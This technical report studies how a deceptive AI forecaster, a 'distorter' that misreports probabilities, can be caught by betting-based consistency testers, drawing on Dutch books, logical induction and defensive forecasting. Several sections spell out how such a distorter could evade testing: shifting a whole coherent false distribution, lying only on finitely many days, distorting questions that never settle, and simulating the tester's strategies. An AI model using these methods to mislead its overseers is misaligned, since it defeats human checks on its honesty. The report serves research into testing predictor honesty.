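# How coherent a distorting predictor must be to pass a tester with limited computing power

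## What a distorting predictor is, and how betting can test it

In this report, a predictor is a system that takes a yes-or-no question and returns a probability. Weather models and language models both do this. Andrews and Sarkar note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) that ensembles of language models now forecast about as well as groups of people. People act on these probabilities. For example, a dam owner who hears that the dam has a 10 percent chance of leaking within ten years will probably put off repairs that a 30 percent chance would have justified. A false probability is also hard to catch, because a 10 percent chance of a leak is compatible with both a leak and no leak.

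A *distorter* is a predictor whose reported probabilities depart from its honest estimates in a way that serves a goal. The goal may come from the developers, or it may have emerged unintentionally in training. The *honest estimate* is the probability the predictor would report if it aimed only at accuracy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor with no stake in the effects of its answers, and uses "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Its standard is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows, by the rules of probability theory, from a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) and a fixed body of data. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of distortion, because an honest predictor can also be wrong if its data or prior is poor, or if it has only enough computing time to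 approximate its posterior.

The *tester* asks the predictor questions and checks its answers by placing notional bets against them. The tester's *budget* is the computing time, number of questions and number of settled bets available to it. A bet is settled once the tester learns the true answer. Settled bets are often the scarcest part of the budget. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that long-term questions are important for decisions but resolve too late to be used for grading forecasts. The tester then has to learn what it can from the answers themselves.

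All these tests use only a model's responses. Inspecting its internal computations for signs of deceit is a separate line of research. Andrews and Sarkar point out that consistency is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match anything that deserves to be called a belief.

### Probabilities as prices

The betting test comes from an argument in the philosophy of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to Frank Ramsey, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The test treats a reported probability as the *price* of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The predictor must buy or sell at that price, whichever the tester prefers. A *trader* is a rule for choosing which shares to buy or sell based on the prices.

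A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit whatever turns out to be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplest example, someone assigns 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. A bookmaker sells that person a bet on each for a total of 1.02, pays out 1 on whichever wins, and keeps 0.02. The bookmaker doesn't need to know which statement is true, so the method is attractive for questions that will not be settled for decades.

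De Finetti's theorem tells us when such a book exists. Take a finite list of statements whose logical relations the tester knows, with a price on each. Either some single probability distribution yields all the prices, or a bettor can make a Dutch book against them. Prices that fit a single distribution are *coherent*. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that coherent prices allow no Dutch book, and this direction of the theorem is the one that protects a distorter. (The largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked also measures how far the prices are from coherence; Andrews and Sarkar compute it with a linear program.)

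### One false answer and what follows from it

Let A be the statement that the dam will leak within ten years. The honest probability is 0.30, and the distorter reports 0.10. This answer is safe on its own, because no bet on just A at a price of 0.10 guarantees a profit.

The tester next asks for the probability of not-A. If the distorter still reports the honest 0.70, the tester buys both shares for a total of 0.80. Exactly one of them pays 1, so the tester gains 0.20 for certain. The distorter can prevent this by reporting 0.90 for not-A. This second answer is also false, but it takes little computation, because the distorter only has to subtract its first answer from 1.

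Now add a condition C, that the decade will be a wet one. The honest estimates are 0.5 for C, 0.5 for A if C holds, and 0.1 for A if C does not hold. Together they imply the honest probability of A:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

Paleka and colleagues use this rule as one of their ten consistency checks. Suppose the distorter answers all three questions honestly while keeping A at 0.10. The tester can again build a Dutch book, but it takes more bets. A bet on "A if C" is refunded to both sides if C turns out false. The tester buys a share in A for 0.10, sells "A if C" at 0.50, sells "A if not-C" at 0.10, and sells four-tenths of a share in C for 0.20. If the dam leaks in a wet decade, the tester gains 0.90 on A, loses 0.50 on "A if C" and loses 0.20 on C, for a net gain of 0.20. The tester also gains 0.20 in the other three combinations of leak and rain.

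At least one of the three answers about rain must therefore change as well. The distorter cannot keep both C and "A if C" at 0.5, because those two alone imply a probability of at least 0.25 for A. If it changed only the probability of C, it would have to report 0, which denies that a wet decade is possible. The table gives two less conspicuous repairs, both coherent.

| Question | Honest estimate | Rain made irrelevant | Whole distribution shifted |
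|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| not-A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A if C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| A if not-C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| C if A | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first repair changes only one of the three answers about rain, but the distorter's answers then imply that rain has no bearing on leaks, which an engineer might find strange. It also forces a false answer to the reverse question, how likely a wet decade is given that the dam leaked. The second repair keeps the answer to the reverse question true but changes the other three answers.

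For any condition D besides rain that bears on the dam, the honest answers for D, "A if D" and "A if not-D" must combine to 0.30. If the predictor's three answers combine to 0.10 instead, at least one of them is false. Ten such conditions force at least ten further false answers, and a tester can also ask about combinations of conditions, where all of those answers have to agree with one another. Bengio and colleagues argue along similar lines that a dangerous predictor would need many false judgments of safety, each consistent with the rest and with the cover story behind them.

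### A false distribution that no bet can catch

However, a single rule can produce all these false answers, and the last column of the table follows it. For any statement Q, the honest probability of Q is 0.30 times its probability if A holds plus 0.70 times its probability if A does not hold. The distorter replaces 0.30 and 0.70 with 0.10 and 0.90 and keeps the two conditional probabilities honest. For C this gives 0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.36, or about 0.40.

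The result is false, but it is still a valid probability distribution. If a distorter answers every question from it, no tester can Dutch-book the distorter, however many questions the tester asks and however much computing power it has. Statements unrelated to A keep their honest probabilities, and no unconditional answer moves by more than 0.20.

The method's basic limit is that a coherent forecast can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 percent, which is absurd but perfectly coherent. Paleka and colleagues observe that answering 50 percent to everything passes three of their checks, including the negation check and the rule about conditions used above. When they adjusted a language model's answers to satisfy selected checks, its forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably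 more accurate.

To expose a coherent distorter, the tester needs settled questions or some independent knowledge of the honest estimate. One settled question is weak evidence, since events with a probability of 0.10 do happen. But suppose the distorter gives the same false answer about twenty unrelated dams. If the honest estimates are accurate, about six dams will leak, whereas the reported probabilities imply two. If the reports were correct, six or more would leak only about 1 percent of the time. A tester that bought one share in each dam would have paid 2 and could expect to collect about 6. However, it would have waited ten years, and this test cannot catch a distorter that gives false answers only to questions that never settle. A tester that already knows the honest estimate can avoid the wait, but it has less need of the predictor.

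### What consistency costs to compute

The recipe for the false distribution assumed that the distorter already has the honest conditional probabilities. One dam and one condition give only four combinations of true and false, but n yes-or-no statements give 2ⁿ, which is more than a billion for thirty statements.

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For example, if the steps grow as the cube of the input size, doubling the input multiplies them by eight. But if they grow as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of statements, adding just one statement doubles the steps, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more statement in the same time.

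Listing every combination is not efficient, and in general no shortcut seems to exist. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the main results, which concern a standard way of writing a large probability distribution as a network of variables that influence one another. Cooper showed in 1990 that computing exact conditional probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem, and most theorists expect none exists. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximating these probabilities is also NP-hard. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, even guaranteeing an error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so if those theorists are right, no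 efficient method can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case. Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996) extends these hardness results to surprisingly restricted kinds of problem.

These are worst cases, and a distorter may not meet them. Inference can be much easier in networks where most variables do not directly affect one another. Huggins also describes a later result by Dagum and Luby, an efficient randomised approximation for networks whose conditional probabilities are not too extreme. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) offers efficient inference for a well-defined class of problems, though one cannot know in advance how demanding a given problem will be. A distorter could also choose a false story that is easy to compute, as the forecaster of 150 percent rises does, but people would not keep consulting such a predictor.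 A story that is false about A, coherent everywhere, and accurate enough on other matters that people keep relying on it may take a lot of computation.

An honest predictor needs nearly as much computation as a distorting one. It too has to compute conditional probabilities, and where it cannot, its approximations may be inconsistent with each other. The tester therefore cannot treat every Dutch book as proof of distortion. Paleka and colleagues make a related allowance for noise, since an election model that gives a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next is inconsistent but still has some value.

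The tester also faces a hard computation. By de Finetti's theorem, checking whether a set of prices is coherent is the same task as probabilistic satisfiability, a known problem in logic, as *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) shows that this problem is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, because the two coincide when every stated probability is 1. Asking more questions never lowers the profit available to a bettor, but it can make that profit harder to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the case in which making the book would require knowing some very complicated logical truth, in which case nobody profits from the predictor's incoherent prices.

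A distorter might have to satisfy every possible check, or only those its tester can run. The first requirement looks prohibitive for any predictor that answers questions about a complicated world. The second could be far easier to meet, though it is harder if the tester picks its checks at random. If 1 percent of the available checks would fail, 300 random ones will find at least one failure about 95 percent of the time, so the distorter has to keep its failures rare across all the checks the tester might choose. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds the weaker requirement into a definition of good reasoning, which requires only that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit the prices.

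## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

### Why coherence asks too much

The questions about the dam and the rain had only a few logical links, all known to the tester, but questions about mathematics or the output of a computer program have far more links than anyone knows. One example is the statement S that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If S is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent predictor must be as sure of S as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. If S is false, the same rule forces its probability to 0. An answer of 0.10 is therefore incoherent either way, although it is the sensible answer for a predictor that has not computed the digit.

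A bookmaker can easily profit from that answer. If the digit is a 7 and the bookmaker has worked this out, it can buy S at 0.10 and gain 0.90 for certain. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in calling the Dutch book standard implausibly strong, because a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the predictor lacks. A predictor safe from every such bookmaker would have to know all the logical consequences of its axioms at once. For arithmetic this is impossible with any amount of computing power, since no program can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof.

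### The criterion, piece by piece

The logical induction criterion replaces the all-knowing bookmaker with a large class of limited ones. Its definition has several parts.

The *deductive process* is a program that publishes a finite set of proved sentences at each step, called a "day", and never withdraws a sentence. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is slow, and the predictor must assign sensible probabilities to sentences the process has not yet published.

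The predictor publishes its prices each day and may revise them from one day to the next. The definition requires only that some program can compute them, however slowly.

A trader then submits a *trading strategy* for the day, which is a list of sentences with a formula for each. The formula turns the prices up to and including today's into a number of shares to buy, or to sell if the number is negative. The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the order. For example, a strategy might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in an amount equal to the gap. This strategy doesn't depend on what the sentence means. A trader is efficiently computable if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so traders are allowed more computing time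 on later days.

Garrabrant and colleagues use *plausible worlds* to value a trader's holdings before the truth is known. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if all the sentences proved so far are true in it and it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It does not have to be consistent with consequences that the deductive process has not yet proved.

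Suppose a trader buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, sells 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 0.98. The net cost is 2.47. If the process has settled the two statements about 1 + 1 but not the conjecture, the plausible worlds differ only in the value of the last share. In worlds where the conjecture is true, the trader has gained 4 − 1 − 2.47 = 0.53. In worlds where it is false, the trader has gained 4 − 2.47 = 1.53.

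Now collect the trader's net worth after every day, in every world that is plausible on that day:

{ net worth after day n in world W : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

The trader *exploits* the prices if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the predictor prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day and the process proves it on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has paid 49.50 by day 99, and in some plausible worlds its shares are still worthless. The proof rules out those worlds on day 100. The trader then holds 100 shares that cost 50 in total and are worth 100, and it gains another 0.50 on every later day. Its possible losses never exceed 49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the prices.

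A trader can exploit a predictor without any bet paying out. Suppose the process proves "A or B" but will never prove either A or B alone. A trader that buys 10 shares of A at 0.20 and 10 shares of B at 0.30 spends 5. At least one of A and B is true in every world consistent with what has been proved, so the holdings are worth at least 10. If the predictor keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. This matters for a tester whose questions settle too late or not at all.

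The definition also doesn't require large gains in every plausible world. Suppose the price of a sentence falls towards 0 although the process never refutes it. A trader can buy one share at no more than 1/2, another at no more than 1/4, another at no more than 1/8, and so on, spending at most 1 in total while its number of shares grows without limit. There is always a plausible world in which every share is worth 1, so this counts as exploitation.

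A predictor meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. Its prices may still be incoherent on any given day. A Dutch book that yields 0.02 once is not exploitation, because exploitation requires gains that grow without limit. A book that depends on a theorem the deductive process has not yet proved can still lose in some plausible worlds, and no trader in the class can place a book that takes exponential time to find. The criterion does imply coherence in the limit of infinitely many days, where every price converges and the limiting prices fit a single probability distribution.

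### A trader who profits from price swings

The proof that prices converge illustrates how the criterion works. Suppose the price of some sentence never settles. Then, for some level p and margin ε, the price falls below p − ε infinitely often and rises above p + ε infinitely often. The obvious strategy is to buy a share below p − ε and sell it above p + ε, for a profit of at least 2ε each time.

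This plan breaks two rules. It is not continuous, because it switches abruptly from buying nothing to buying a whole share. And if the trader doesn't limit its purchases, it might buy 10 shares before one upswing, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after. Each round makes a profit, but the possible loss grows without limit, so the trader does not count as exploiting the prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues repair the plan by keeping the trader's holdings between 0 and 1 share and phasing its orders in gradually. Take p = 0.50 and ε = 0.10. The trader starts buying when the price drops below 0.45 and buys up to its full share at 0.40 or below. It starts selling above 0.55 and sells everything at 0.60 or above. In between it does nothing. One swing might go like this:

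| Day | Price | Order | Shares held | Cash so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | buy 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.172 |
| 2 | 0.38 | buy 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.400 |
| 3 | 0.57 | sell 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.172 |
| 4 | 0.62 | sell 0.6 | 0.0 | +0.200 |

Each share bought and later sold earns at least 0.10, since the trader never buys above 0.45 or sells below 0.55. Its net loss can never exceed 0.50. If the swings go on forever, its gains have no limit, whether the sentence is true, false or undecidable. The trader also needs little computation, because it only has to track its own past orders. A similar trader exists for every sentence and every choice of p and ε, so a logical inductor's price for any one sentence can make only finitely many swings of a given size. A distorter that meets the criterion therefore cannot keep raising and lowering its answer to the same question forever to suit different users.

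### Listing the traders and capping their losses

For every deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program and prove that it meets the criterion. It isn't obvious that any program could, since the class contains infinitely many traders.

The algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No general method can tell which programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs, each with a program and a polynomial time limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n, only the first n traders take part. The algorithm runs each trader's program for as many steps as its limit allows, and if the program doesn't produce a valid strategy in time, that trader orders nothing.

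The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. It makes one copy of the trader with a loss limit of 1, another with a limit of 2, and so on. If an order could push a copy's losses past its limit in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down until it can't. If the original trader's losses have already reached the limit in some plausible world, the copy stops trading. A trader that exploits the prices has bounded losses by definition, so for some limit the cap never takes effect, and that copy makes the same trades as the original.

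Next the algorithm adds all these orders together, giving the copy of trader k with loss limit b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The weighted loss limits sum to 2, so the combined trader cannot lose more than 2. If any copy makes unlimited gains, the combined trader gets a fixed fraction of them, so its gains are also unlimited. The predictor therefore only has to resist the combined trader to resist every trader on the list.

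The last step is to find prices for day n at which the combined order gains at most 1/2ⁿ in any world. Over all days these gains sum to less than 1. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the prices, and so no efficient trader does.

These limits also bound how much an individual trader can take from the predictor. The combined trader's net worth is at least the copy's gain divided by 2^(k+b), minus 2, and it stays below 1, so the copy's gain stays below 3 × 2^(k+b). With a loss limit of 3, this bound is 24,576 for trader 10 and more than 10³¹ for trader 100. Actual gains may be far smaller than these upper bounds. But the protection against traders late on the list is very weak in practice, even though the criterion applies equally to all traders.

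### Finding the neutral price

When the market prices only one sentence, the last step is simple algebra. Suppose trader X orders 10(0.7 − p) shares at price p. It buys one share at 0.6 and sells one at 0.8. At 0.7 it orders nothing, so it cannot gain whether the sentence is true or false.

Add trader Y, which orders 5(0.4 − p) shares. The combined order is

10(0.7 − p) + 5(0.4 − p) = 9 − 15p,

which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price X buys one share and Y sells one. If the sentence is true, X gains 0.40 and Y loses 0.40; if it is false, X loses 0.60 and Y gains 0.60. The predictor loses nothing in either case, because the two orders cancel.

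This is also how the algorithm learns. Suppose X and Y bet in the same way on a long series of similar sentences and most of them turn out to be true. Y's losses mount until the algorithm has to scale down Y's order. When the order is half its former size, the neutral price is 0.64, and once Y has stopped trading, the price is 0.70. Even very simple capped traders can give the algorithm useful corrections, such as one that only checks whether the prices of a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1.

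Some traders place a nonzero order at every price. If a trader wants to buy 3 shares at any price, the algorithm sets the price to 1, where a buyer cannot gain. If a trader sells at any price, the algorithm sets the price to 0.

With many sentences, the prices have to be found together, because an order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment rule that adds to each price the number of shares ordered at that price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point unchanged. At such a point, every order is either zero, a purchase at a price of 1, or a sale at a price of 0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm allows a gain of 1/2ⁿ because its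 prices have to be fractions that a program can write down, so it uses a point close to the fixed one.

There may be many such points. For example, a trader that orders 1 − a − b shares of both A and not-A, where a and b are their prices, orders nothing when the prices sum to 1. For the leaking dam, it therefore places no order at 0.10 and 0.90 or at the honest 0.30 and 0.70.

The method fails if a trader's orders can jump as prices change. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5". It is true exactly when its price is below 0.5, so a trader that buys one share below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise would gain at least 0.5 whatever the price. A continuous trader has to pass gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it orders nothing. In effect, continuous traders have access to prices only at limited precision. When a predictor faces a series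 of such sentences, its prices get so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below 0.5.

### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) used a simpler version of the neutral price before logical induction existed. It describes a game with three players. In each round Skeptic, the tester, announces how many shares it will buy or sell at each possible price p. Forecaster then announces a price, and Reality reveals whether the event happened. Skeptic's order must again be a continuous function of p. Forecaster announces a price at which the order is zero. If there is none, it announces 1 when Skeptic always buys and 0 when Skeptic always sells. With this strategy, Skeptic's capital never increases, whatever Reality does.

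Perdomo and Recht write in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) that Vovk and colleagues first proposed the method, but *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with essentially introducing it earlier. Takemura's 2004 lemma, which appears in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, extends the result well beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

The quality of the forecasts depends on which bets Skeptic makes. Perdomo and Recht show that if Skeptic only checks whether the average forecast matches the frequency of rain, Forecaster can pass by giving rain a probability of 1 after every wet day and 0 after every dry day. After T days, the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at most 1/T, although the forecasts may be useless for planning. Vovk and colleagues note that if Skeptic only looks for events that happen more often than forecast, Forecaster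 can pass by forecasting a probability of 1 every time.

More demanding bets give better forecasts. Vovk and colleagues test for calibration, which requires that events given a probability near 0.3 happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other value. Skeptic's order at price p is the sum of outcome minus forecast over all past rounds, with more weight on rounds where the forecast was close to p. If events forecast near 0.3 have happened too often, Skeptic will buy at 0.3, and Forecaster must find another price.

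They ran this on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and found the neutral price by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. The forecasts were nearly identical to those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the share of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros and rose again during the ones, after stalling around 0.5.

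The method has the same weakness at a jump. The statistician Philip Dawid constructed a Reality that produces a 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and a 0 otherwise, so no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against it. Defensive forecasts approach 0.5 against this Reality. They are still strictly wrong, but nobody who reads them to a finite precision can detect the error. To pass tests with sharp cut-offs, a forecaster seems to need some randomness, which the minimax arguments for passing tests use.

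Defensive forecasting differs from logical induction in two big ways. It handles one question per round, and the answer arrives before the next round begins, whereas a logical inductor must price many linked sentences at once, some of which never settle. Forecaster also learns Skeptic's bet before making its forecast, but a logical inductor must find prices that hold up against every trader on its list, because any of them might be betting.

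### What resisting a class of traders costs

A predictor needs little computation to pass a tester that announces its bet. Perdomo and Recht calculate that if the bet combines d separate tests, each forecast takes time roughly proportional to d. For 1,000 tests and a precision of one in a million, the predictor halves its search range about 20 times and evaluates all 1,000 tests each time, for a total of around 20,000 small calculations. This is only about 20 times the computation the tester needs to evaluate its own bet once.

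A predictor that doesn't know which bet to expect can simply run every trader in the class. Suppose the tester picks one of a million programs, each of which takes one second per question. The tester needs one second, while a predictor that runs them all needs a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The tester therefore has a reason to keep its strategy secret, unless the predictor has enough computing power to run the whole class.

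Two other steps in Garrabrant and colleagues' construction also take a lot of computation. To cap losses, it checks every plausible combination of true and false for the sentences traded so far, and m independent sentences allow up to 2^m combinations. To find prices, it tries every possible list of fractions until one works, checking each list against every combination.

A predictor can sometimes account for many testers without simulating each one. In the calibration test of Vovk and colleagues, Skeptic mixes a dense family of small bets, one for each narrow range of forecasts. The mixture reduces to a single formula over past rounds, so the computation per forecast grows with the number of rounds, not the number of bets. No such shortcut is known for the class of all polynomial-time traders, which share no structure that would allow one.

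For that class, the definitions also imply a lower limit on the computing power a predictor needs. The earlier sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.5. If the predictor could compute this price in polynomial time, an efficient trader could run the predictor's program in advance and place a fixed order to buy one share if the price will be below 0.5 and sell one share if not. A fixed order is continuous, so the rules allow it. The trader gains at least 0.5 on each such sentence, and it never risks more than 1 if it waits for each bet to settle before placing the next, so it exploits the prices. A logical inductor for arithmetic therefore cannot compute all its own prices in polynomial time, and it needs more computing power than these traders to resist them. The argument depends on questions about the predictor's own answers, and a predictor that never faces such questions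 might need less computing power.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no definite running time for their algorithm, noting that it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They say they chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices need to converge, but leave its size as an open problem.

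One proven limit on convergence holds for every logical inductor over a theory able to describe computer programs. No computable rule can give, for each provable sentence, a day after which its price stays within a given distance of 1. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any sentence has a proof by searching both for a proof and for a day past the rule's deadline on which the price was still too low. The first search would succeed for a provable sentence and the second for an unprovable one, because a logical inductor's prices for unprovable sentences stay below 1 in the limit. But no program can decide provability in general, so no such rule exists. A user therefore cannot work out in advance when such a predictor's answers will be reliable.

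Garrabrant and colleagues call the choice of polynomial time "not crucial to the definition", and in the longer paper they explain that they chose it for its convenient mathematical properties. The construction works for any class of traders that a program can list. Limiting traders to linear time, or to a number of steps proportional to n², would produce what they call a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. The sentences can also be about things outside mathematics, such as the pixels of a webcam image or, presumably, the state of a dam, as long as something reports facts about them over time.

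A predictor built to resist testers limited to n² steps can therefore run faster than one built to resist every polynomial-time tester, but it has no guarantee against a tester that can take n³ steps. With the extra time, that tester may find a pattern in the prices that no trader on the predictor's list could find.

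## Which distortions a logical inductor may still contain

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their criterion for honest reasoners that lack the time to prove everything, and they do not discuss predictors that mislead on purpose. But the criterion applies only to the prices, not to the reasons behind them, so a distorter can meet it too. This section's claims about distorters are inferences from their theorems.

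### False prices on finitely many days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two predictors' prices differ on only finitely many days and one predictor is a logical inductor, so is the other. They call this closure under finite perturbations. For example, if someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, it would still be a logical inductor. This holds mainly because a trader orders only a finite number of shares on any one day, so false prices on finitely many days can add only a finite amount to the trader's gains, which is not enough for exploitation.

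Suppose the dam owner asks about the dam on day 23. The distorter reports 0.10, the owner cancels the repairs, and from day 24 on the distorter reports the honest 0.30. A trader programmed to exploit the lie could buy a share on day 23 and sell it on day 24, gaining 0.20, but only once. So the criterion alone never rules out one decisive lie, or even a lie a day for a million days, as long as the lies eventually stop.

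A logical inductor cannot keep making distortions forever, even rare ones, if a trader can easily recognise when they occur. Suppose the distorter prices a new dam at 0.10 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and corrects the price to 0.30 the next day. Powers of ten are easy to recognise, so a trader can buy on those days and sell a day later. It gains 0.20 each time, so its total profit grows without limit, although it buys its hundredth share only on day 10¹⁰⁰.

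The theorem on preemptive learning covers patterns of this kind in any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list. If every sentence past some point in the sequence eventually reaches a price of at least p, then the price of the nth sentence on day n must already be at least p, minus a margin that shrinks to zero as n grows. This holds even if the sentences are never settled, because a trader can profit from the price correction itself. A distorter therefore cannot keep misleading people when they first ask and correcting itself later.

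### Questions that never settle

If the owner repairs the dam, nobody will learn whether it would have leaked without the repairs, so a distorter has wide freedom on questions like this. A logical inductor's limiting prices must fit a single probability distribution, but that distribution can be the false one about the dam.

That distribution multiplies the honest probability of each scenario by 1/3 if it includes a leak and by 9/7 if it doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues do not consider this kind of reweighting, but their definitions suggest that it turns one logical inductor into another.

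Suppose a trader could exploit the distorted prices. Then a second trader could copy it against the honest prices. When the original buys a share of C, the wet decade, at the distorted price of about 0.405, the copy makes four trades:

- It buys 1/3 of a share of "C and A" and 9/7 of a share of "C and not-A". Both statements have an honest price of 0.25, so this costs about 0.405.
- It sells 0.135 shares of A at 0.30 and 0.521 shares of not-A at 0.70, which brings in about 0.405.

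The copy pays nothing overall. It gains or loses exactly 1/3 as much as the original if the dam leaks, and exactly 9/7 as much if the dam holds. So if the original's losses are limited and its gains grow without limit, the same is true of the copy. The copy would then exploit the honest prices, which is impossible if they belong to a logical inductor. As the honest prices change from day to day, the distorter keeps the ratio of the two factors fixed and rescales the total to 1. A full proof would also have to handle days on which the honest prices are slightly incoherent.

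The distorted price follows the honest price to 0 or 1 if the question is settled, but it can stay distorted forever if the question never is.

The argument fails if the distorter multiplies by 0, because the copy then gains nothing in the scenarios with a leak. This matches the earlier result that the price of a sentence cannot fall to 0 in the limit unless the theory refutes it, which Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. They also calculate how far above 0 the price must stay. If φ is a sentence that the theory never refutes, then

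limiting price of φ ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a positive constant that depends on the predictor. For a sentence that takes 100 bits, the second factor is about 10⁻³⁰. A distorter could therefore price a real danger at one in a million forever. A related theorem protects whole theories. If a program can list infinitely many sentences that are consistent with one another and with the axioms, a logical inductor must leave some positive probability that all of them are true.

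Logical links between sentences also limit the distorter. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of seven sentences, and exactly three sentences in each group are true. The seven prices must then sum to nearly 3 in the long run, even if the proofs arrive much later. This constraint doesn't determine how the 3 is divided among the seven sentences, so the distorter has some freedom in dividing it if no efficient trader can find a pattern in which three are true.

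### Lasting bias on settled questions

The criterion is much stricter about questions that settle. The table gives the main theorems. In each of them, an efficient program lists the questions, and the theorem concerns the price of the nth question on day n. A *selection rule* is an efficient rule that gives each question a weight between 0 and 1, where the weights sum to infinity. The weights may depend continuously on the prices published so far.

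| Theorem | Further conditions | What must hold in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Provability induction | The theory proves every sentence | The price tends to 1 |
| Recurring calibration | The theory proves or refutes every sentence, and the price lies between a and b infinitely often | Among the sentences priced between a and b, the frequency of truth tends to a value from a to b, if it converges |
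| Recurring unbiasedness | The theory proves or refutes every sentence, and a selection rule picks some of them | The average gap between price and truth among the selected sentences tends to 0, if it converges |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | As above, and an efficient program can work out each selected answer before the next selected question | The average gap tends to 0 |
| Learning pseudorandom frequencies | The theory proves or refutes every sentence, and under every selection rule the fraction of true sentences tends to p | The price tends to p |

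Provability induction stops a distorter from forever pricing a recognisable class of truths clearly below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. For each input n, the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down, but proving it may require running the program for a very long time. A trader can buy one such statement whenever its price is clearly below 1, wait for the proof, collect the profit and start again. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price the nth statement near 1 by day n, however long its proof takes.

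The proviso "if it converges" excludes sequences on which the frequency of truth never settles down. Suppose questions come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a different remote digit of π decides all the answers in each cluster. A predictor that cannot compute the digits should report 0.5 each time. If the first two clusters are false and the third is true, 90 percent of the first 111 answers are true. If the fourth is false, the figure drops to 9 percent. Even an undistorted predictor looks badly biased at both points. For such sequences, the two "recurring" theorems guarantee only that the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of truth comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, or, for calibration, that the frequency of truth comes arbitrarily close to the right range infinitely often.

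A tester can avoid the problem by betting on only one question per cluster and waiting for its answer before betting on the next. The feedback theorem covers bets spaced out this way. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem, which uses only selection rules that spread their weight out over time. This version requires prices near 0.5 even for the clusters.

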